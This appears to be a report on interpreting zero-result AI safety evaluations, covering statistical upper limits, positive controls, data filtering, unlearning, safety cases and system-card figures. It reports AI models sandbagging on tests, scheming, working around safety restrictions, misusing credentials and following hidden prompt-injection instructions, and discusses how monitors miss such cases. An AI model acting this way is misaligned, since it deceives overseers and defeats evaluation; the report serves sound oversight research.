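| 90 of 100 | 84% | 6.1 |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 10 |

The table assumes no false positives. If the method brings out the behaviour in all n capable control models, its chance of missing a capable model could still be about 3/n, by the rule of three. Failing to bring out the behaviour in the model being tested then divides the odds that it is capable by at least about n/3. Training on a single example restored the performance of both sandbagging models in the final AISI contest, but two controls are far too few to justify much confidence. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to give any statistical guarantees.

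Controls may also be easier to unlock than the model under test. Password-locked models follow a simple rule that researchers trained into them, and a model that hides an ability for other reasons may be harder to change. If the tested model recognises the test and the control does not, the measured rate will again be too high. Kaur observes that AI companies often build models that could be used as controls but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

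A campaign of 100 adaptive prompts counts as one trial, because the 90% success rate on controls describes the whole campaign. A failed campaign therefore divides the odds that the model has the ability by ten. Applying the 90% rate to each prompt would wrongly divide those odds by 10¹⁰⁰.

A second failed campaign doesn't always add as much evidence as the first. If a campaign misses one control in ten by chance, a second team starting afresh could succeed where the first failed, so two failures divide the odds that the model has the ability by 100. But if the method never works on one capable model in ten, the second failure adds nothing, and the odds still fall only by a factor of ten. Running the campaign several times on each control would show which is the case. If it misses the same controls every time, trying a different method will help more than repeating the old one.

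### How long a failed attempt remains informative

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so refusals did not limit the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

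The newer models act as positive controls for the older one. On its own, Sol's failure could have meant that the network was impossible to break into or that the test software was faulty. The newer models' 23 successes rule out both explanations, which makes it more likely that Sol lacked a necessary skill, at least with the tools AISI gave it. Even so, 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%.

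Sol's result gave no reassurance about its successors. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended network until April 2026. When Wallace and colleagues published their tests of gpt-oss in August 2025, both gpt-oss and o3 were scoring zero on much simpler networks. The tests differ, so these results don't measure how fast models improved, but the zeros would have been a poor guide to what models could do a year later.

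The result of a failed attempt can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because someone may later find a better prompt, build better scaffolding or collect the training examples that the first evaluators lacked. If a company has already released the model's weights by then, it cannot withdraw them. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which better scaffolding might partly correct.

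A model's results on easier tasks can give some warning that it may later solve harder ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared Astra with Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite. Astra is more likely to solve some with better tools or more attempts, because it succeeded more than twice as often as Sol on hard challenges, the next category down.

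## Evidence that a model cannot do something

Positive controls make a failed elicitation attempt more informative, but they still leave the evaluator with only a count of zero successes. To conclude that a model cannot do something, the evaluator also needs a reason it would fail, such as a lack of tools, knowledge or skill. Some of these reasons apply only to one product, while others may still hold after someone downloads and retrains the model.

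### Limits of the system

The strongest evidence available is a missing tool or a restricted output format that makes the probability of a behavior exactly zero, but it covers only what the restriction blocks. A model that can answer only A, B, C or D cannot write out a dangerous procedure, but its answers may still reveal one. If the procedure has 20 details with ten plausible options each, a user can identify each detail with two questions, since two answers can distinguish up to 16 options. The user could therefore extract the whole procedure with 40 questions if the model knows it and answers correctly.

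The restriction also has to stay in place. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes inability arguments from control arguments. Both can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims only that the model could not do so under the existing restrictions. The fact that a model lacks a tool supports only a control argument.

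*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says such a control argument depends on nobody modifying the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities and nobody stealing the model's weights. It also mistakenly uses refusal training to support the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Further training can remove refusals almost completely, as OpenAI's researchers showed with gpt-oss.

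A developer can also build a restriction into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to concentrate what a model learns about a subject, such as virology, in a separate module. The developer can remove the module for users who don't need it, and the remaining model behaves approximately like one trained without that material. This limits misuse by users of the reduced model, but not by someone who steals the complete one.

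### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms from biology papers that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

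The researchers tested the models on questions about the removed subjects. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

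O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times the amount that models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

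This is good evidence that jailbreaks and light retraining would not restore the ability, but the retraining budget was small. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. They treat this as the cost of reversing the filter, although O'Brien and colleagues reported that the model resisted fine-tuning up to that point, not that it fully recovered the ability. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker who could spend at least 20,000 times as much.

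Filtering also does little to stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on the dangerous subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A user gains little when a model repeats an answer they supplied, but may gain more if it can combine several documents into a working plan.

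Filters can miss material too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts were "a type of bacteria".

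The results for protein models are less reassuring. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters without any viral proteins, which made them worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance of even the largest model for less than $80. An attacker might not need the missing data, because fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins made up 63% of its original deficit on viral ones.

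### Knowledge that training removed or hid

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. If the model then fails every question on the subject, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. To tell the difference, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Any large improvement on the rest had to come from knowledge still in the model.

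When an unlearned model was retrained on some of the facts it had been made to unlearn, its accuracy on the remaining facts reached at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This result is for facts from the model's original training, and it held for all three unlearning methods tested, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The retraining itself seems to have taught the model little about the remaining facts, because a model that had never seen a set of invented people with random birth years reached at most 31% accuracy on them after retraining, compared with 25% for guessing.

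The test is much less informative when it recovers nothing. Deeb and Roger warn that if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some of them may not reveal the others. They also had less success recovering birth years that they had taught a model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. With two of the methods, they recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy, which is close to what guessing would produce.

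Unlearning can be very easy to undo. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can have the same effect. A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore restore a dangerous ability without knowing it. An evaluator should treat unlearning as evidence about how the model behaves before further training, and as very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

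### The cost of relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why testing behaviour alone is not enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained only to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

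Evaluators can measure how far a model is from having an ability by how much training it needs to gain it. As with fine-tuning for elicitation, this measurement means little until they compare it with the amount of training needed by a similar model that never saw the material.

Even this comparison depends on how well the developer filtered the data. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's unlearned model regained its ability with two-thirds as much medical text as a model with document filtering needed, but only one-thirteenth as much as a model with token filtering needed. Unlearning looks fairly successful compared with document filtering, but token filtering left the model much further from having the ability.

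*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression. Every 50 training steps, an extra step made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
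| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression meant that the largest model needed 20 times as much training to relearn, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train it. The document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This is consistent with the resistance to 305 million tokens of training in *Deep Ignorance*, because the goals were different. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer difficult questions. The amount of training needed to relearn therefore has to be measured on the ability that matters.

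The suppressed model was harder to teach than one that had simply missed most of the medical documents, so something besides missing knowledge must have made relearning harder, such as changes that make this kind of training less effective. An attacker may find a way around such changes. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings and recovered the accuracy of a model protected by a method designed to obstruct fine-tuning. The amount of retraining measured in a test is therefore an upper limit on the amount needed, because someone may know a more efficient method. If a small amount restores the ability, that is strong evidence that the model was close to having it, but a large amount shows only that the methods tried so far require a lot of training.

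### Distance on easier tasks

Two models can both score zero on a ten-step task even if one cannot do any of the steps and the other fails only the last. The second could succeed as soon as someone supplies the missing step. The milestone method can distinguish the two because it tests each step separately. Recording only the first step a model fails is not enough, because a model that cannot do the first step may still be able to do the other nine.

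Small improvements at each step can also produce a sudden change in how often a model completes the whole task. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten steps, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and at 90%, about once in three. A test of 50 complete runs would usually record no successes for the first model, even though it already passes each step half the time.

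Evaluators can sometimes argue that a model cannot do a dangerous task by showing that it lacks a skill the task requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. For manipulation, the required skills might include planning and understanding what other people believe. Failure on an easy test of such a skill is better evidence than failure on the whole task, because it implies a wider gap between the model's ability and what the task requires. But the argument fails if the task can be done without that skill.

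Google DeepMind uses a similar margin to decide how long a result remains valid. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level of each capability. If a model stays below them, the company assumes that models developed before its next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) object that developers are trying to improve many of the underlying skills, so the company needs to say what would invalidate its conclusion.

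In hacking, a large margin has lasted little more than a year. Both gpt-oss and o3 scored zero on simple simulated networks, and only 16 months later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest network. A claim that rests on a large margin in hacking should therefore expire within months.

### What a proof can cover

Testing can only sample inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all inputs within a range. To verify a neural network, a program calculates limits on its output when the input stays within stated limits. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and the output

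y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the first term is between 0 and 0.2 and the second is between 0.4 and 0.6. The output therefore cannot exceed 0.8 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

The true maximum is 0.6, because the two terms never reach their highest values together. The program can lower its limit to 0.7 by splitting the range at 0.5 and treating each half separately. In a large network, the gap between the computed limit and the true maximum grows from layer to layer, and removing it can require an enormous number of splits.

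Researchers have proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, such as what they advise when another aircraft is within a certain range of distances and speeds. They have also verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but typically only to show that tiny changes to one image would not change its label. These networks are far smaller than a large language model, and the properties are much easier to state than "gives no dangerous help".

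Proving that a model never gives dangerous help would require a mathematical definition of dangerous help. That is hard to write because whether an answer is dangerous depends on its correctness, what the user already knows and what other answers they have received. If a judge model's verdict served as the definition, the proof would show only that the judge model flags none of the answers, and some of those could still be dangerous. Plain sampling also gives every possible text a positive probability, so a proof could at most show that a dangerous answer is very unlikely. The proof would not apply to a fine-tuned version of the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

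Clymer and colleagues list formal certification as an argument that a model behaves well, not that it is incapable. Proof is more promising for the simple software that enforces a limit on the system. For example, a developer might prove that a filter only passes on commands from an approved list. The developer wouldn't need to define danger or analyze the model, but someone would still have to check that the approved commands are harmless.

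### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its outputs. If they find a mechanism that carries out a dangerous task and show that it works, they have strong evidence that the model can do the task. If they find nothing, the model may lack the mechanism, or they may have looked in the wrong place or used a method that cannot detect it. Such a null result needs positive controls as much as a failed elicitation attempt does.

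Deeb and Roger point out that probes often fail to find knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, even in models that will still reveal it when jailbroken. A probe reads the model's activity on a particular input, so it can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but not used for that input.

Probes can also suggest knowledge that a model doesn't have. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, yet a probe could use their internal activity to identify medical text almost as well as with an unfiltered model. The filtered models could apparently recognise the subject as unfamiliar. A probe for distinguishing neurology articles from infectious disease articles worked less well on the filtered models. An evaluator therefore needs to look for something that requires the dangerous knowledge, not just recognition of the topic.

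O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered versions of their models, which could help measure how reliable such methods are. If a method cannot tell the two versions apart, then finding nothing in a new model is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Telling them apart would be encouraging, but would not show that the method works on larger models or other abilities.

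### The inability argument in safety cases

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument in six premises:

1. A red team has identified ways in which the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed test tasks that the model would have to be able to do in order to carry out these plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
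4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do such tasks.
5. The model will remain incapable throughout its deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with the model and its users.

All six have to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 53%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 40%.

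An evaluator can check the third premise directly and support the fourth with positive controls. The first and second require judgement about how an attack would work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from hacking. The developer claims that a model cannot raise a technical person without security expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure. Evaluators test this with hacking exercises and set the pass mark by measuring how well people at each level do without the model.

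Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if the same attacks are easy for people and models, but a model with uneven skills might fail at an attack people find easy and succeed at one they find hard. The researchers also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. They assume some things without evidence, including that they have identified every important reason a test might understate a model's ability.

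The fifth premise is hard to defend for a model that anyone can download and retrain. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can set an expiry date and repeat the tests.

The sixth premise is the weakest. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of every plan or find the best scaffolding for every task. If the team overlooks a plan, no test task covers it, and the model's failures on the other tasks don't reveal the omission. Clymer and colleagues suggest arguing that better scaffolding would make only a small difference, or monitoring progress and reassessing the model. Monitoring helps only if the developer can still act on the results.

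In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these skills.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these skills on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment. They also found no definition of severe harm, and no clear statement of whether the argument covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and other software.

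The reviewers' most serious objection was that severe harm may not require great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved. But they show that one change by someone with the right access can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, and a model with that access might not need to stay hidden afterwards. If so, tests for top-level stealth measure the wrong skill, and even a score of zero on them would not establish that a model is safe.

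In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They treated DeepMind's argument as a possible part of the company's own safety case. They found that safety cases for the underlying model would help such customers build a control argument, but the leading developers do not currently provide them. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mainly on inability arguments at first, then on control arguments as models became more capable.

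## Writing a claim that the evidence supports

The reader of a safety case must decide whether to release the model. A test with no failures can settle that decision only if someone has said beforehand how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### How strong the evidence must be

Let O be the odds, before the test, that the model's risk is unacceptable. Let L be the *loss ratio*, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when

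P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

which means that the odds of "unsafe" must be at most 1/L. A test result multiplies the starting odds by its likelihood ratio, so Kaur arrives at the rule

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O)

If a wrong release would be 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, then releasing it is justified only if the test result is at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

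The required ratio depends heavily on the starting odds. With the same loss ratio, someone who starts with a 10% chance that the model is unsafe needs a ratio of 0.09, while someone who starts with 90% needs 0.0011. If the starting chance is below about 1%, the rule permits release with no test at all, so whoever chooses the starting odds can settle the decision in advance. Developers should therefore publish O and L and fix both before seeing the results. Kaur also wants them to register the behaviours, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria beforehand.

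Current practice is looser. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data on each new model and then decides by general impression whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions and agrees with Anthropic's latest one on biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have changed that decision.

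### An invented case

Suppose a company wants to release a chat model that will receive 10 million messages a day. Users can send it prompts but cannot download it. The target behaviour is a reply that gives a correct, important step in making a nerve agent when the user has not already supplied that step. The company sets L at 100 and starts from even odds.

The company first replays 20,000 recent conversations and has the new model write one reply to each. The judge flags none, which gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate of flagged replies. The judge caught 75% of planted cases, so the corrected limit for dangerous replies is 0.02%. At 10 million messages a day, that allows up to 2,000 dangerous replies. This calculation treats the 75% as exact. If 75% is instead a cautious lower limit on the judge's sensitivity, and the company wants 95% confidence overall, the limit is about 0.025%,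 or 2,500 replies a day.

To apply the decision rule, the company has to say what rate would be unacceptable. Compared with a model that practically never fails, a model with failure rate p has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.75p)^20,000

This ratio falls to 0.01 when p is about 0.031%. The test therefore meets the company's standard only for ruling out models that would give at least 3,100 dangerous replies a day. For a model that would give one a day, the ratio is 0.9985, so if even one is too many, the company has learned almost nothing from the test. Lowering that ratio to 0.01 would take about 61 million clean replies.

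Few of the replayed conversations related to nerve agents, so the company also asks chemists to write 200 direct requests. It steers a copy of the model away from refusing, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would attempt an answer. The highest estimate for any request is one attempt in 50,000 responses. The chemists read 1,000 of the steered copy's attempts and find no correct step, which puts the success rate at no more than about 0.3% per attempt.

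Multiplying the two figures gives about one dangerous reply in 17 million responses. At 1,000 such requests a day, that would be one case in about 45 years. This is far more reassuring than 2,000 a day, but it rests on more assumptions: that the steered copy's attempts are as good as the original's would be, that the importance sampling did not miss a common kind of attempt, and that users ask in similar words without a jailbreak. The company can report the figure as an estimate for these requests but not as an upper limit for deployment.

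Finally, three teams work separately for 80 hours each, using jailbreaks, tools and light fine-tuning, and none of them gets a correct step from the model. The same procedure succeeded on nine of ten control models known to have the ability, and gave no false positives on models without it. The table shows how much three failures lower the odds that the model has the ability, depending on the procedure's true success rate and on whether repeating the procedure can catch a capable model that the first attempt missed.

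| Success rate on capable models | Three failures divide the odds by, if each campaign is a fresh chance | If it always misses the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as measured | 1,000 | 10 |
| 61%, the lower limit from ten controls | 16 | 2.5 |

Only the most favourable entry provides the factor of 100 that the company needs. Kaur calculates that three campaigns are enough to reach a ratio of 0.01 when each succeeds on 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones, but this assumes that the rates are known and the campaigns are independent. More controls would help. The company would need success on 13 out of 13 controls if the campaigns are independent, but on 299 out of 299 if the procedure always misses the same models.

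Multiplying in the result from the replayed conversations to make up the shortfall would be wrong, because that result compares two failure rates, while the campaigns compare a model that has the ability with one that lacks it. In Kaur's comparison of one observed failure with a clean test, mixing the two questions makes the failure's advantage look like a factor of 18 instead of 1.7.

### The claims that follow

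The company can make three separate statements:

- In 20,000 replies to conversations sampled at random from last month's traffic, the judge flagged no reply that gave a correct step in making a nerve agent. Allowing for a judge that catches 75% of cases, the rate on such conversations is below 0.02% with 95% confidence, which is equivalent to 2,000 replies a day.
- On 200 direct requests without jailbreaks, the model attempts an answer in an estimated one response in 50,000 at most. None of 1,000 attempts by a steered copy was correct.
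- Three 80-hour campaigns failed to bring out the behaviour. The same procedure worked on nine of ten capable models. This is evidence that the model lacks the ability within that budget, but it does not meet the company's standard of 100 to 1.

Given these results, the company should not release the model based on an inability argument. It could test more controls, or it could make a mistake less harmful by adding a separate chemistry filter or admitting only vetted users. If either safeguard lowered L to 10, a factor of ten would be enough, and three of the four entries in the table would provide it. The published claim should then cover only the model with that safeguard, because the model alone would still not meet the original standard.

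### Wordings that claim too much

Each of these sentences could easily appear in a press release about the invented model.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot help make nerve agents." | The campaigns had a limited budget, and the evidence falls short of the company's own standard. |
| "The failure rate is 0%." | That is the observed rate. The true rate could be as high as 0.02%. |
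| "There is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.02%." | A probability for this model requires a prior. |
| "There will be at most 2,000 cases a day." | The limit covers conversations like those replayed, and attackers may write different ones. |
| "Extensive red-teaming found nothing." | It leaves out how much effort the teams made and how often that effort works on a capable model. |

"We observed no harmful outputs" may be true, but it leaves the reader to guess how often harmful outputs could still occur. Kaur gives the example of a developer that runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench to test for a behaviour that would occur about once in 10,000 prompts. If it finds no harmful outputs, the developer can claim only that the rate is below an upper limit of one in 174, and Kaur thinks it should publish that number instead of just saying that it observed none. Rescoring or regrouping the same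 outputs afterwards cannot strengthen the evidence.

Developers can also claim too little. A clean run of AdvBench shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by more than a factor of ten. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any that system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) contained. The invented company can say that its 20,000 clean replies practically rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 on ordinary conversations. Kaur's table of permitted claims is awkward to use because a developer has to know roughly how common the behaviour is before looking up what a clean test shows. It is easier to start with an unacceptable rate and check whether the test was large enough to rule it out.

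### What a report of a zero should contain

A reader needs the following to check the claim or redo the calculation:

- The target behaviour, defined precisely enough that two people would classify the same output in the same way.
- The trial unit: a response, a prompt, a whole agent run or a whole campaign.
- The exact number of trials and of cases, in that same unit, with the number of responses per prompt and any groups of related prompts.
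- The judge's sensitivity, with the number and style of the planted cases.
- The source of the inputs and their date, along with the tools, sampling settings and safeguards in use.
- The elicitation effort, including hours, methods, computing budget and number of training examples.
- The results of the same effort on positive controls and on models without the ability.
- The upper limit, its confidence level and its assumptions.
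- The conditions under which the claim expires, such as a date, a new version of the model, a new tool or a newly published attack.

Kaur's template has 22 fields and covers much of the same information, though it has no separate field for the judge's sensitivity or for expiry. It adds an entry that developers may be reluctant to fill in. If they suspect that a behaviour is too rare for any feasible test to detect, they must say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.

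Most of this takes no new experiments, since a developer already has the counts and settings when the test ends. The controls take more work. A developer that has not run any can still say so, so that readers know they cannot judge how much evidence the failed campaigns provide.

### How system cards report zeros

Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures from 2023 to May 2025 found only one result with an exact count and an exact total. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, does considerably better. The table lists six results of zero from the card, with upper limits calculated from its counts assuming independent trials and a perfect judge.

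| Test | Cases | Trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in coding tasks | 0 | 369 requests | 0.81% |
| The same, with a stronger attacker | 0 | 2,826 requests | 0.11% |
| Hidden instructions in a web browser, safeguards on | 0 | 1,100 attempts | 0.27% |
| Taking an action 1% of the time without help | 0 | 4,000 samples | 0.07% |
| Sandbagging on chemical and biological tests | 0 | 500 transcripts | 0.60% |
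| Sandbagging on hacking tests | 0 | 300 transcripts | 0.99% |

In the coding tests, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them. The counts of zero successful attacks cover only the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. When a safety classifier flagged a request as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened with 95% of requests in the first test and about 64% in the second. Counting every request, the attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time against the first attacker and 56.87% against the stronger one. Customers use the whole system, so these are the rates that matter for the product without its additional safeguards. The classifier may also have passed the most dangerous requests to the older model, in which case the zeros would overstate how well Fable 5.1 resists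 attacks. Anthropic explains this arrangement clearly and gives both sets of figures, but a reader who saw only "0 of 2,826" would be misled.

The browser test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario are related. In Anthropic's results without safeguards, all 29 successes fell in ten scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have spread them over about 26. Under a beta-binomial model with that much clustering, ten attempts in a scenario count as fewer than four independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.8%. The clustering might be different with safeguards on. The attacks were also developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so finding no successes with safeguards is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to Fable 5.1.

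A model could pass a small test and still cause harm in a large deployment if it deliberately acted badly at a very low rate. In the fourth test, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", 1% of the time. In each of three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. A model following the instruction correctly would have done so about 40 times, so this result is strong evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not act at the requested rate under those conditions. When the prompt supplied a random identifier or a procedure for generating randomness, the model took the action, but less than 1% of the time. Anthropic does not find the low rate reassuring in itself, because a model that acts below its target rate is harder to catch with a fixed-size test.

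The findings of zero sandbagging are much weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest. A grader model read the 800 transcripts and rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the grader would detect a real case. In AISI's contest, skilled auditors found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of a model that was sandbagging on most tasks.

Other results in the card have no denominator. Anthropic monitored the model's internal use and found it working around safety restrictions in "less than 0.01%" of completions, but found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. Without the number of completions, readers cannot calculate upper limits on how often the behaviours it did not find might occur. If there were ten million completions, "less than 0.01%" could mean anything from one case to almost 1,000.

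One of the card's zero results also depends heavily on which tasks Anthropic checked. A classifier for misuse of passwords and other credentials never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training tasks. Across all of the model's training tasks, including some newer ones, the same classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes, counting attempts that the model abandoned.

Before publishing the card, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the section on alignment. Mythos 5 wrote that the list of the tests' blind spots left out their thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. That reply is close to the declaration in Kaur's template, but the template would also require Anthropic to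 name the behaviours and the other evidence it relies on for each.

### Updating the claim after release

Once a model is in use, every message that a monitor checks is another trial. Suppose the invented company releases its model and has the judge read a random 1% of messages, or 100,000 a day. If the judge finds nothing dangerous in 30 days, that adds three million clean trials, and the upper limit on dangerous replies falls from 2,000 a day to about 13. These trials also come from real use of the new model, so the company no longer has to assume that replayed conversations resemble real use.

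Suppose that the judge flags one reply during the month and a chemist confirms that it gives a correct step. The upper limit is then about 21 such replies a day, still nearly a hundred times lower than before release. But that reply shows that the model has the ability, whatever the three campaigns suggested. Because the judge reads only one message in 100 and misses a quarter of the cases it reads, the best estimate is that about 133 such replies went out that month. The company has to make its decision again with this information, even though it can now make a much stronger claim about the rate.

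If a company checks every message, the only dangerous replies it overlooks are those the judge misses. If the judge has an independent 25% chance of missing each one, a day with three dangerous replies has less than a 2% chance of passing without a flag. OpenAI has come closer to this with GPT-6 Astra by monitoring all external use that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Checking every message still won't catch dangerous replies in a style the judge never recognises, so a company also needs to plant new test cases regularly, including some written by the released model.

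Monitoring can also reveal behaviour that pre-release tests did not cover. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic ran before deploying an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, more widely as an internal agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A review that short could hardly include the long, networked tasks that worried Anthropic most.

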